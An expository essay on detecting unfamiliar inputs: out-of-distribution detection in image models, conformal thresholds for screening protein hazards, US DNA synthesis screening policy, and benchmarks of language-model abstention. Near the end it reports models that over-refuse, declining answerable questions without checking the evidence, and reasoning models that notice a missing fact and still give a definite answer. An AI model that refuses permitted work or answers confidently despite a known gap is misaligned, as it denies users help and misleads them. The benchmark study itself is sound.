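Generative models can fail to detect unfamiliar images, even though they learn what familiar data look like. In 2018, *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* reported that models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. The paper suggests the models captured low-level statistics, such as relations between neighbouring pixels, more than the objects in the pictures.

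High likelihood also doesn't mean that an image is typical. Suppose each of 10,000 independent numbers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The most likely point has every number equal to 0, but nearly all samples are about 100 units away from it. A detector that rejects only low-likelihood inputs would accept this point, even though a sample would almost never land near it.

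Li and colleagues give a more basic reason for the failure. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an image x comes from an unfamiliar source depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x), and a model of familiar images gives only the denominator. In one of their examples, familiar data are normally distributed with mean 0 and unfamiliar data with mean 2, both with variance 1. Ranking points by their likelihood under the correct model of the familiar data gives an AUROC of about 0.855. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, gives 0.921 because it ranks points as more unfamiliar the further right they are.

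In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove that likelihood is the best possible score if unfamiliar data are spread evenly over all possibilities. The best score is the ratio of the density of unfamiliar data to the density of familiar data, and an even spread makes the numerator constant. Real unfamiliar images are rarely spread this evenly.

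Since 2018, researchers have tried to fix likelihood-based detection in several ways, including comparing two models' likelihoods and correcting for how complex an image is. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that these methods still reduce the model's output to one or a few numbers. Modeling features instead of pixels has worked better. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) found that likelihood performed about as well as the best other methods when they applied it to the features of a pretrained network. The 2018 failure is therefore not a fault of likelihood in general, but the feature-based method depends on how good the features are.

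### Whether classifiers answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that better scores can't solve the problem if they come from a classifier trained only on familiar classes. As with the airplane, logits show only uncertainty between known classes. Feature-based scores measure whether an image's features are unusual, not whether the image comes from outside the familiar classes. Training doesn't require the classifier to learn the information needed to determine that.

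Classifiers are unsure about ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes, because more than one label is correct, even though the objects are familiar. Logit scores separated these photographs from images of unfamiliar classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The classifiers also labelled pictures of striped patterns as confidently as familiar images. Across 14 models and three sets of unfamiliar images, a detector using the maximum softmax probability accepted an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar images at the 95% threshold.

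Feature-based detection fails for a different reason. Li and colleagues trained a small network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats', because the network could tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning what separates cats from dogs. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

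Sometimes the features contain the information needed to detect unfamiliar images, but a detector can't identify which features matter. Li and colleagues measured this with an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. They treat any error the oracle makes as irreducible, because the features don't separate the two groups. They also restricted the Mahalanobis score to the combinations of features that worked best for a given set of unfamiliar images. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but combinations chosen for one set made detection worse on others. Balachandran found a similar gap in 19 settings with images, documents and text, where a model trained with labels had AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00 and no detector without labels matched it.

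This evidence has two weaknesses. The oracle is linear, so a more flexible one might find information it misses, and "irreducible" may be too strong. Also, many images in Textures, one of the three sets of unfamiliar images, belong to ImageNet classes. This overlap can't explain most of the failures, though, because the maximum softmax probability did worse on ImageNet-OOD, whose makers inspected every image to remove familiar classes. It accepted 56% to 83% of images there, depending on the model, compared with 48% to 71% on Textures.

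### Training on outliers, measuring more doubt and adding scale

Outlier exposure is the most direct attempt to fix this problem, and it works very well on small benchmarks. Wang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on six other datasets. Outlier exposure raised the average AUROC from 0.934 to 0.986 when the maximum softmax probability was used as the score.

The earlier success of training on sample outliers did not carry over to larger tests. With photographs of places as the outliers, the AUROC rose only from 0.80 to 0.82 on the easier set of new ImageNet classes, and it fell from 0.88 to 0.79 on the easier set of unfamiliar bird species. Wang and colleagues attribute the earlier success largely to overlap between the training and test outliers. They found it difficult to choose outliers that represent everything a large classifier might encounter.

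An explicit "anything else" class has the same weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the extra class, but it didn't reliably put hamsters and mice there, which are closer to porcupines.

Another approach measures uncertainty about the classifier's parameters, for example by training several networks and checking whether their predictions differ. This uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows. With unlimited pictures of cats and dogs, it would disappear, even though airplanes would be just as unfamiliar. In a three-class experiment, Li and colleagues found that detection based on this uncertainty became worse as they added familiar data.

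Larger models help considerably. The smallest network in the comparison, ResNet-18, accepted 83% of ImageNet-OOD images when scored by maximum softmax probability. The largest, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on a huge collection of internet images, accepted 56%, or 45% when scored by its largest logit. Even with DINOv2's features, the oracle's error was above 5%. A detector that accepts nearly half the unfamiliar images would be a poor safeguard for a research system.

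### Detectors built on large pretrained models

If a classifier's training discards useful features, one reply is to use features from a model that learned something broader. DINOv2 learns from images without class labels. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used its features without further training and measured the distance to the nearest ImageNet images. At the 95% threshold, this simple detector accepted an average of 29.3% of the images in four standard collections and 8.9% in two collections meant to be harder. Its performance on the standard collections was comparable to that of specialised methods. (The standard ones include Places and Textures, so mislabelled images may explain why it seemed to do worse there.)

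When Zhao and colleagues trained DINOv2 further on ImageNet's classes, detection worsened on three of the four standard collections. This fits Li and colleagues' explanation that learning to separate known classes can remove the information that distinguishes an unknown one. The result also shows that the problem is much smaller for a detector that doesn't depend on that training.

Vision-language models offer another way out, because they can compare an image with the names of things outside the familiar classes. CLIP, the best-known example, learned from captioned images to place a picture and its description close together. A method called NegLabel adds the names of many unfamiliar things to the list of familiar classes and uses the score

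S / (S + N)

where S is the image's total similarity to the familiar names and N is its total similarity to the others. Each similarity is exp(c/0.01), where c is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely the image and the name point in the same direction in the model's feature space.

Suppose the airplane picture has cosine similarities of 0.20 with "cat", 0.18 with "dog" and 0.27 with "airplane". If "cat" and "dog" are the only candidate names, softmax over the similarities multiplied by 100 gives "cat" a probability of 0.88. Adding "airplane" as an unfamiliar name lowers the combined probability of the two familiar names to (e²⁰ + e¹⁸) / (e²⁰ + e¹⁸ + e²⁷), or about 0.001, and the detector flags the picture as unfamiliar.

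*Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that NegLabel, using a large version of CLIP, averaged an AUROC of 0.948 on the four standard collections and accepted 23.8% of the unfamiliar images. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* that detectors of this type outperformed those that use images alone. The vision-language detectors tolerated noisy images well but were very sensitive to the wording of the names and descriptions.

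These results may overstate how well the models handle unfamiliar objects. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey, notes that CLIP has probably seen many of the supposedly unfamiliar classes during pretraining. It recommends testing on specialised material such as pathology slides and satellite images. Li and colleagues found that models detected ImageNet-OOD images much better if their pretraining had included ImageNet-21k, the larger collection those images came from.

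Rozumnyi and colleagues made a harder test from mistakes in ImageNet. They started with 2,597 photographs that a recent relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators examined each one, using a description from GPT-5.4, a reverse image search and pictures of similar classes, and a third helped resolve disagreements. They kept 655 photographs that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes. One showed a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray.

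Every combination of the eight trained classifiers and 21 scores accepted at least 64.4% of these unfamiliar objects at the 95% threshold. The table shows how SigLIP2, a vision-language model, did with different lists of names.

| Names available to SigLIP2 | Outsiders accepted |
|---|---|
| The 1,000 familiar classes only (best score) | 71.8% |
| Also 5,000 names from a general dictionary | 68.9% |
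| Also close relatives of each class, suggested by a language model | 51.3% |
| Also the true names of the outsiders | 6.0% |

When given the right names, the model could separate most unfamiliar images from familiar ones, so its features contained the necessary information. But it needed a list that included the right alternative. A hazard detector built this way would have the same weakness as a list of prohibitions, because somebody would have to think of each new danger in advance.

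The test is deliberately hard. ImageNet's labellers had put every photograph in the test in the wrong class, and more than half show close relatives of that class. On 11 older collections, the best score for EVA02-L accepted between 1.2% and 48.2% of the images, so the new figures shouldn't be generalized to all unfamiliar images.

People found the photographs difficult too. The relabelling project had marked 474 of them as belonging to no ImageNet class, but the later annotators found a valid ImageNet object in 197 of these. They could not decide on an answer for 980 of the 2,597 photographs. If a system sends such cases to a reviewer, the reviewer may also be unsure whether the item is new.

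### When detection is learnable

The experiments don't show whether a better method could catch every kind of unfamiliar image. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied this question mathematically in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*. In their setting, a detector trains only on familiar data and is then tested on a mixture containing an unknown share of unfamiliar data. Detection is learnable if a single training method, given enough familiar examples, can get as close as desired to the best available detector for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar sources under consideration.

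If those combinations include every possible one, detection isn't learnable, except in trivial cases. The proof uses a condition that any learnable problem must meet. Let R_in be a detector's average loss on familiar data, R_out its average loss on unfamiliar data, and α the weight given to the unfamiliar data. For every α from 0 up to 1, the condition is

min [(1 − α)R_in + αR_out] = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out

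The right-hand side allows a different detector for each kind of data, while the left-hand side requires one detector for both. Suppose 20% of the images from each source are of a kind that both sources produce equally often. A detector that accepts every image makes no mistakes on familiar images, and one that rejects every image makes none on unfamiliar images, so the right-hand side is 0. But a single detector must either accept or reject each shared image, whichever source it came from. With α = 0.5 and a loss of 1 per mistake, its loss is at least 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the condition fails.

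Fang and colleagues prove that, even without the overlap, detection isn't learnable if the available detectors have limited complexity (a finite VC dimension) and can accept infinitely many inputs. The training data include examples of what to accept, but they don't show where in the remaining space the unfamiliar inputs will be. For the standard neural networks they study, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. The number of possible digital images of a given size is finite, but there are 256¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the theorem guarantees little for a training set of realistic size.

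Detection becomes learnable under stronger assumptions. If the familiar data can come from only a finite number of distributions, detection is learnable exactly when one detector can be nearly optimal on both the familiar data and every possible unfamiliar source. It is also learnable, under some technical conditions, if every unfamiliar input is at least a fixed distance from all familiar ones. A nearest-neighbour detector then succeeds given enough examples. An airplane among cats and dogs probably meets that assumption, but an unfamiliar fish among a thousand familiar classes may not. Fang and colleagues describe a theory of these near cases as an open question and conclude that no single algorithm will work everywhere.

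Later work has softened the result. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, adapted the theory to commonly used measures and again found both impossibility theorems and practical cases where those theorems don't apply. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, no longer require one number of examples to be enough in every case, and several of the negative results then become positive. This gives an operator only limited reassurance, because the number needed may depend on facts about the data that the operator doesn't know.

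### A change of style or a change of kind

An image can be unfamiliar because it shows a new kind of object, which researchers call a semantic shift, or because it shows a familiar kind in a new way, which they call a covariate shift. Wang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has learned to recognise cars by day. A bicycle would be a semantic shift, and a car at night would be a covariate shift.

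Most scores respond both to new kinds of object and to familiar objects in an unusual style. Wang and colleagues tested an ordinary ImageNet classifier, using its largest logit as the score. It was better at detecting familiar objects in drawings, sculptures and other artistic forms (AUROC 0.87) than new classes of object in photographs (0.75 to 0.80). This can make a detector look better than it is when the unfamiliar test images come from a different collection, because it may be responding to differences in how people took or selected the photographs. Rozumnyi and colleagues avoided this by taking all their images from ImageNet.

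Whether a method is prohibited depends on its kind, meaning what it does. Instructions for making a nerve agent are just as dangerous in an unusual notation, while the plastic-digesting bacteria might appear in an ordinary microbiology write-up. A detector that responded mainly to style would escalate the nerve agent instructions because of their notation rather than their danger, and would fail to escalate the bacteria.

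Style still matters if it stops the system from recognising a hazard it already knows, just as darkness may stop the car from recognising another car. It is usually better to train the system to recognise the hazard in more forms than to make it unsure about anything unusual, which can do damage. For example, Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure reduced a classifier's accuracy on familiar objects in new styles by more than 10 percentage points.

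Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the 95% threshold, it accepted about 95% of sentence pairs from a collection based on image captions. They count this as a failure, but the task was the same and only the source of the sentences had changed. If BART judged the new pairs correctly, there was no reason to flag them.

What counts as a new kind also depends on the purpose. Li and colleagues describe a collection that contains a thousand breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, and a generative model that learns these frequencies will rate an ordinary dog as far more unusual than an ordinary cat. Someone looking for animals other than dogs and cats needs a model that treats all dogs as one group. For a prohibition, it is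 useful to group methods that could do similar harm, though they may have little in common in their chemistry, biology or wording.

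## DNA and protein sequences of unknown function

Grouping methods by the harm they could do requires knowing what they do, and in biology that knowledge is often missing. Most genes encode a protein, a chain of amino acids that does some job in the cell, and biologists can sequence a gene long before they learn what its protein does. When the J. Craig Venter Institute published JCVI Syn3.0, a bacterium it had stripped down to the genes it needs to live, nearly 20% of the bacterium's protein-coding genes had no known function.

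An automated system that designs proteins may produce many sequences of unknown function. Computational biologists predict a function for such sequences only when they can limit the error rate. Companies that make custom DNA compare each order with sequences from known dangerous organisms and check who is buying.

### Setting a threshold from known examples

To guess what a new protein does, biologists usually search for similar proteins that someone has already tested. The search program returns a similarity score, and a person has to choose a cutoff for it. Boger, Chithrananda and colleagues (2025) note in *Functional protein mining with conformal guarantees* that this is hard with Protein-Vec, a neural network for such searches, because nearly all its scores fall between 0.9995 and 1. They chose the cutoff by conformal prediction, using proteins held out from training.

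The same method can set the threshold of a hazard screen. Suppose a laboratory has 99 known hazardous sequences that it kept out of the screening model's training data, and it is willing to miss 5% of hazards.

1. The model gives each of the 99 sequences a hazard score.
2. The laboratory sorts the scores from lowest to highest.
3. It works out how many of the 99 the screen may miss. The share missed must be no more than α − (1 − α)/n, where α is the permitted miss rate and n is the number of examples. Here that is 0.05 − 0.95/99 = 4/99, so the screen may miss four.
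4. It sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, and the screen flags any new sequence that scores at least that high.

This works because, if a new hazardous sequence comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The screen misses it only if its score is one of the lowest five, which has a probability of 5/100.

This argument holds even if the model is poor. A model that scores hazards no higher than harmless sequences still misses only 5% of hazards, but it also flags about 95% of the harmless ones.

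The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 examples that the laboratory might have collected. For any one set, the true miss rate typically differs from 5% by about two percentage points, and for about one set in forty it is above 10%. The 5% is also an average over kinds of hazard, so if four of the 99 examples belong to one rare family of toxins and have the four lowest scores, the screen could miss nearly every member of that family and still meet its limit.

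A stricter limit on the miss rate requires more examples. The formula in step 3 gives a negative number unless the number of examples, n, is at least (1 − α)/α, which is 19 for a 5% miss rate and 999 for a 0.1% miss rate. A laboratory with fewer examples can meet the limit only by flagging everything.

### What the method found in real proteins

For the genes of Syn3.0, Boger and colleagues limited the false discovery rate, which is the share of reported matches that are wrong, instead of limiting misses. *Leveraging conformal prediction to annotate enzyme function space with limited false positives* explains that biologists care about this rate because each false match can waste a laboratory experiment. With the rate set at 10%, the method matched 39.6% of the unknown genes to proteins of known function and abstained on the rest. On proteins with known answers, however, the same limit kept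 only about a quarter of the true matches.

The 10% may be too optimistic for Syn3.0. Boger and colleagues set the threshold using proteins from known families, but the Syn3.0 genes were unknown because standard search programs had found nothing similar, so their proteins are probably harder to match. The researchers checked one gene by comparing the predicted shape of its protein with that of a known DNA-cutting enzyme, which is weaker evidence than a laboratory test of what the protein does.

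A second experiment used CLEAN, a model that classifies enzymes by the reactions they speed up. Boger and colleagues gave it a fragment of an antibody against the COVID-19 virus, which isn't an enzyme. Both of CLEAN's usual selection rules assigned enzyme classes to the fragment, and one of those rules has to return at least one class for any input. With a conformal threshold, the same model returned none. Like the airplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs, the antibody belonged to none of the available classes, and here the remedy was to allow an empty answer. But this was a single example, and the antibody was very different from an enzyme.

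The conformal threshold also classified real enzymes better than the two usual rules when the calibration and test proteins came from the same collection. Its F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of right answers found, was 57.7 out of 100, against 52.0 for the better of the two rules. On a harder collection of enzymes that databases had often mislabelled, the scores were 49.6 and 49.5.

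### Hazards unlike the known examples

The guarantee depends on the examples being exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Ordinary new proteins come close to meeting this condition. Boger and colleagues compared proteins that entered a database between May and December 2022 with those that entered in the following six months, and found nearly the same distribution of errors in both groups. The threshold can therefore remain valid for a protein that is new to the database.

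A threshold can miss far more when it is used for a different task. In another experiment, Boger and colleagues set a threshold to miss 1% of related proteins in one collection, then used it to narrow down a database of 2.3 million predicted structures before a slower, more accurate search. The threshold discarded an average of about 18% of the strong matches that the slower search would have found, and 71% for one query protein. This didn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover a change of task, but an operator who kept quoting the 1% figure would have greatly understated the losses.

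A new kind of hazard breaks exchangeability in the same way. Suppose 10% of future hazards work by a mechanism that none of the 99 examples share, and all of them score below the threshold. The screen then misses 5% of the familiar hazards and all of the new ones:

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145

The overall miss rate is nearly three times the permitted rate, but nothing in the 99 examples shows this. Collecting another thousand hazards of the old kinds would make the threshold more precise but wouldn't help with the new kind.

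One extension of conformal prediction handles changing data by weighting each example according to how much more common its kind will be in future. Suppose 90 of the 99 known hazards are bacterial proteins and nine are plant proteins, but future hazards will be split evenly between the two. Each plant example then needs ten times the weight of a bacterial one. The new sequence also gets a weight, and if its share of the total is above the permitted miss rate, the screen flags it regardless of its score. A new plant protein would have a weight of 10 out of 90 + 90 + 10 = 190, or 5.3%. If the permitted miss rate is 5%, the screen would flag every new plant protein, because nine plant examples are too few to justify passing any.

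A careful system should behave this way, but someone has to supply the weights. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) shows that such guarantees are possible in principle for any data distribution, but calculating them requires knowing how the data are changing. This is easier when a research system picks its next sequences by a known rule, because the rule shows how the mix of sequences will shift, though not which of the new sequences will be harmful. There are no data from which to estimate a weight for a kind of hazard that nobody has seen, and the system would first have to recognise the sequence as a new kind, which is the problem that image detectors struggled with.

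Another extension lowers the threshold after each miss and raises it otherwise. Over a long run, this keeps the miss rate near its limit even if the data change unexpectedly. However, it depends on someone discovering the misses. That works for forecasts that can be checked the next day, but a missed biological hazard may be discovered only after it has done harm.

### How suppliers screen DNA orders

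Researchers who want a particular gene usually order it from a company that builds DNA chemically. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the screening of these orders to 2002, when scientists chemically synthesized poliovirus. Private groups developed the first screening software for suppliers in the mid-2000s.

Screening software compares an ordered sequence with a database of known organisms and toxins to find sequences of concern, which are those linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Under a framework that the US government issued in 2024, a sequence was of concern if its best match was to an organism or toxin on one of two federal control lists, unless an unregulated organism or toxin had the same sequence. Dangerous bacteria share much of their DNA with harmless relatives, so without this exception reviewers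 would face too many false alarms. According to a guide for suppliers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), the software had to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides, the units of DNA, and suppliers could exempt sequences that met the definition but posed no known risk.

The supplier also checks the customer. Guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2023) recommends verifying the identity of everyone who places an order. If the software finds a sequence of concern, the supplier should follow up to check whether the order is legitimate. A university virologist with a plausible project may receive DNA that the supplier would refuse to send to a buyer who can't explain the order.

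This follow-up is escalation, and it gives the reviewer information that the software lacks, because a DNA supplier can ask what the sequence is for. The experts who reviewed drug impurities had more chemical knowledge than the software but mostly studied the same molecules.

### The US policy of 5 November 2026

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which replaces the 2024 framework. (DNA and RNA are nucleic acids.) NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, summarises what it requires. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier has to

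- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides to a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep its records for at least eight years.

The main change is that NIST will now test screeners and suppliers with trial attacks. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the old system relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. NIST will also set the standards and maintain both the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. Benchtop machines will have to run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

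Under the policy, screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, suppliers will report concerns they can't resolve, and NIST will standardise the deadlines and procedures. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The requirements take effect in stages and apply in full from October 2027. They don't cover privately funded work, although the policy encourages suppliers to screen all orders. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole market. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand.

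Reviewers may be in short supply. NIST's duties depend on available funding. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the policy to create a huge amount of work for institutions' biosafety officers, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on coverage in *Science*.

### What happens to a sequence that matches nothing

Under the 2023 guidance and the 2024 framework, the extra checks begin when the software finds a sequence of concern. A sequence that resembles nothing in the database doesn't count as one, so the supplier verifies the customer's identity and fills the order. The software hasn't determined whether the sequence is hazardous, but the supplier treats the lack of a ruling as permission.

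Broader screening definitions still don't cover proteins of unknown function. Guidance from 2010 covered only regulated organisms and toxins, and the 2023 version extended it to any sequence that contributes to disease or toxicity, according to *synthetic nucleic acid screening* from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies. The 2024 framework was due to adopt a similar definition in October 2026, but only for sequences *known* to contribute to these harms, and nobody knows whether a protein of unknown function does.

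As NTI and CITI Program describe it, the November 2026 policy does not require holding an order just because the sequence's function is unknown. It relies on NIST's list and algorithm to identify sequences of concern. If the algorithm only looks for matches, orders for unmatched sequences will still go through, though with better customer screening. NIST could instead treat the lack of a match as a reason for review.

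A rule like that would trigger many reviews. Ordering all the protein-coding genes of Syn3.0 would have triggered a review for nearly one gene in five. Using Boger and colleagues' annotations to clear genes with a harmless predicted function would reduce this to about 12% at best, and laboratories order many harmless sequences. Whether the reviews would be worthwhile depends on how often unmatched sequences turn out to be hazardous. Drug companies could estimate the equivalent figure from Ames tests, but there is no comparably cheap test for whether a protein could do harm.

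The reviewer might not be able to judge the hazard any better than the software. Asking about the customer's purpose can expose bad intentions, but it is much less useful for preventing accidents. If an automated research system at a respected university orders a protein it has just designed, the customer is legitimate and the purpose is honest, but the university may know no more than the supplier about what the protein does.

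### Screening by predicted function

An alternative to screening by similarity is to predict what a sequence does and flag it if the function is dangerous, whether or not the sequence resembles one from a listed organism. Proteins with quite different sequences can share a function, such as damaging cell membranes. Redesigned proteins have exposed gaps in similarity screening, and developers have since partly fixed them. NTI wants Congress to authorise NIST to test screeners against AI-designed sequences.

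Screening targets don't yet directly measure the ability to assess sequences of unknown function. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) propose in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that by 2030, 90% of suppliers should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Unless those tests included proteins of unknown function, a supplier could meet the target without being able to assess them at all.

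Function is hard to predict, even for proteins that look familiar. Boger and colleagues note that two enzymes can share more than 90% of their sequence and do different things, and that changing a single amino acid can alter a protein's function. Structure isn't a reliable guide either, because some proteins have similar shapes but entirely different functions. *Confident and Wrong* (2026), a study based on private data from the company Aether Biomachines, concludes that a model's confidence in a protein's structure is a poor basis for choosing proteins by function.

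Many of the best predictors also work by comparison with known proteins. Protein-Vec can recognise distant relatives that older programs miss, but the function it reports always comes from a protein already in the database. It therefore has no way to recognise a mechanism that biologists haven't yet described.

Methods for detecting when protein predictors are unreliable are improving. Protein language models learn patterns in amino acids as a chatbot's model learns patterns in words. A method from Emory University (2026) compares how such a model encodes natural proteins with how it encodes random ones. If a protein's encoding looks like that of a random sequence, the model has probably learned nothing meaningful about it. Bromberg Lab's *ProtTale* describes a protein's function and estimates how reliable that description is. On 1,031 proteins unlike those in its training data, it was about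 as accurate as four other programs, but the programs succeeded on different proteins. Disagreement between several predictors might therefore be a useful reason to escalate, as it was between the two kinds of toxicity model.

These signals concern whether the predicted function is right, not whether it is dangerous. An unreliable prediction is a reason to withhold a "harmless" ruling, but most proteins with unreliable predictions may still be harmless. For now, it makes sense to use predicted function in addition to the lists. A credible prediction of a dangerous function would send an order to a reviewer even without a match. A sequence with no reliable prediction would go to a reviewer only if something else about the order raised concern. This would still let through an unfamiliar hazard ordered by a customer with a good reputation.

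Even a correct prediction of a gene's function can miss the hazard. A program might recognize that the plastic-digesting gene from the soil bacteria codes for an enzyme that breaks down a common polymer, and find no dangerous function, because the possible harm lies in the gene's spread. Likewise, the danger of mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells built from mirror-image molecules, would not come from the function of any single gene. To catch such hazards, someone has to consider what the finished organism would do outside the laboratory, and a supplier who sees only a DNA order may never learn what the organism is.

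## Language models asked questions that cannot be answered

A language model can read a full description of a method and reason about it. Unlike the software that screens DNA orders, it could consider what plastic-digesting bacteria would do outside the laboratory. But if the description doesn't establish whether the method is hazardous, the model has to withhold a ruling. Researchers have mostly tested this ability with ordinary questions that have no good answer.

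One unanswerable question is how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the question leaves out. A reliable model would ask for the weight, and a model that states a dose must have made up a weight.

### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) use the dog question to introduce *AbstentionBench*, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and many answerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, or leave out a necessary fact. In others, the user's intention is unclear, the answer depends on personal opinion, or the answer may have changed since the model's training. For mathematics and science, the researchers took questions from three existing tests and deleted everything before each one's final sentence.

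They gave the questions to 20 models, most of them from 2024, and had a small language model decide whether each response was an abstention, counting caveats and partial answers as well as "I don't know". Its decisions matched human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little. The main score was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

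Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers and close to zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average recall, but no model led on every dataset. Size made almost no difference, as Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often.

### What training for reasoning did

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and developers often train them by rewarding correct answers to problems that software can check. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even on mathematics and science, the subjects they were trained on. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made its answers more accurate, but its abstention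 stayed the same or got worse.

Two pairs of models are weak evidence for a general effect, but other results also support one. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during the early stages, then fell after the stage that rewarded checkable answers. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of six open models and found that the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining, relative to how well they answered ordinary questions.

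Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more when Kirichenko and colleagues added a prompt describing the situations in which a model should not answer. The share of abstentions that were mistaken did not rise significantly.

### Late-2026 models

The leading models have clearly improved, although newer tests use different questions, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those from AbstentionBench. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, launched a quiz of difficult factual questions. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and abstaining leaves the score unchanged. On a scale from −100 to 100, the best models scored only slightly above 0. On the October 2026 version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, even though the firm had removed questions that had become too easy.

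A model can answer many questions correctly and still guess often. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, more than any other model, but its net score was 46, so it must have answered 22% wrongly. That is about 69% of the questions it didn't get right. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the equivalent figure was only 11%. Its net score of 54 implies that it answered about 59% of all questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. Carbon gave fewer correct answers than Fable but scored higher because it abstained more. All the questions have answers, so the quiz measures whether a model abstains when it can't answer correctly, which is easier to define than whether a question can be answered at all.

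*EarthRecord* (2026), a test of AI agents that study changes in land use from satellite images, includes 12 questions that the available evidence can't settle. Each model tried each question three times. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of the 36 runs, but Gemini 3 Flash abstained in only 5. On this evidence, a strong reasoning model can abstain reliably, and the 24% drop doesn't describe the best current models.

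Some language models now abstain too much. GPT-6 Astra declined to answer in 39% of its runs on EarthRecord's image-recognition questions, all of which have answers. It declined 25 of these questions all three times, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time. Astra and two similar models typically gave up after two or three steps, mostly without looking at an image. An agent that escalated hazards this way would send reviewers cases that it could have settled by looking at the evidence.

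The text surrounding a question can also affect whether models abstain. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tests models that search for passages to help answer a game player's questions. Ten models correctly abstained on 57.4% of the unanswerable questions when they saw the question alone, but on only 50.9% when it followed a description of the player's situation. A research system would usually face a hazard question in the middle of other work, so tests that present the question alone may overstate how often it would abstain.

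### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Kirichenko and colleagues noticed that reasoning models often expressed doubt in their working and then gave a definite answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*. They gave five open reasoning models mathematics problems that lacked a necessary fact or were otherwise impossible to solve. The prompt told the models not to add assumptions and to respond "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

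On 284 unanswerable problems, the models abstained correctly between 17% and 54% of the time. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same family, which was not the case for the Llama models in AbstentionBench. In some failures the model invented an answer, and in others it kept reasoning until it ran out of space, often after noticing the problem's flaw. The weakest model invented answers to 28% of the problems and did not finish 55%.

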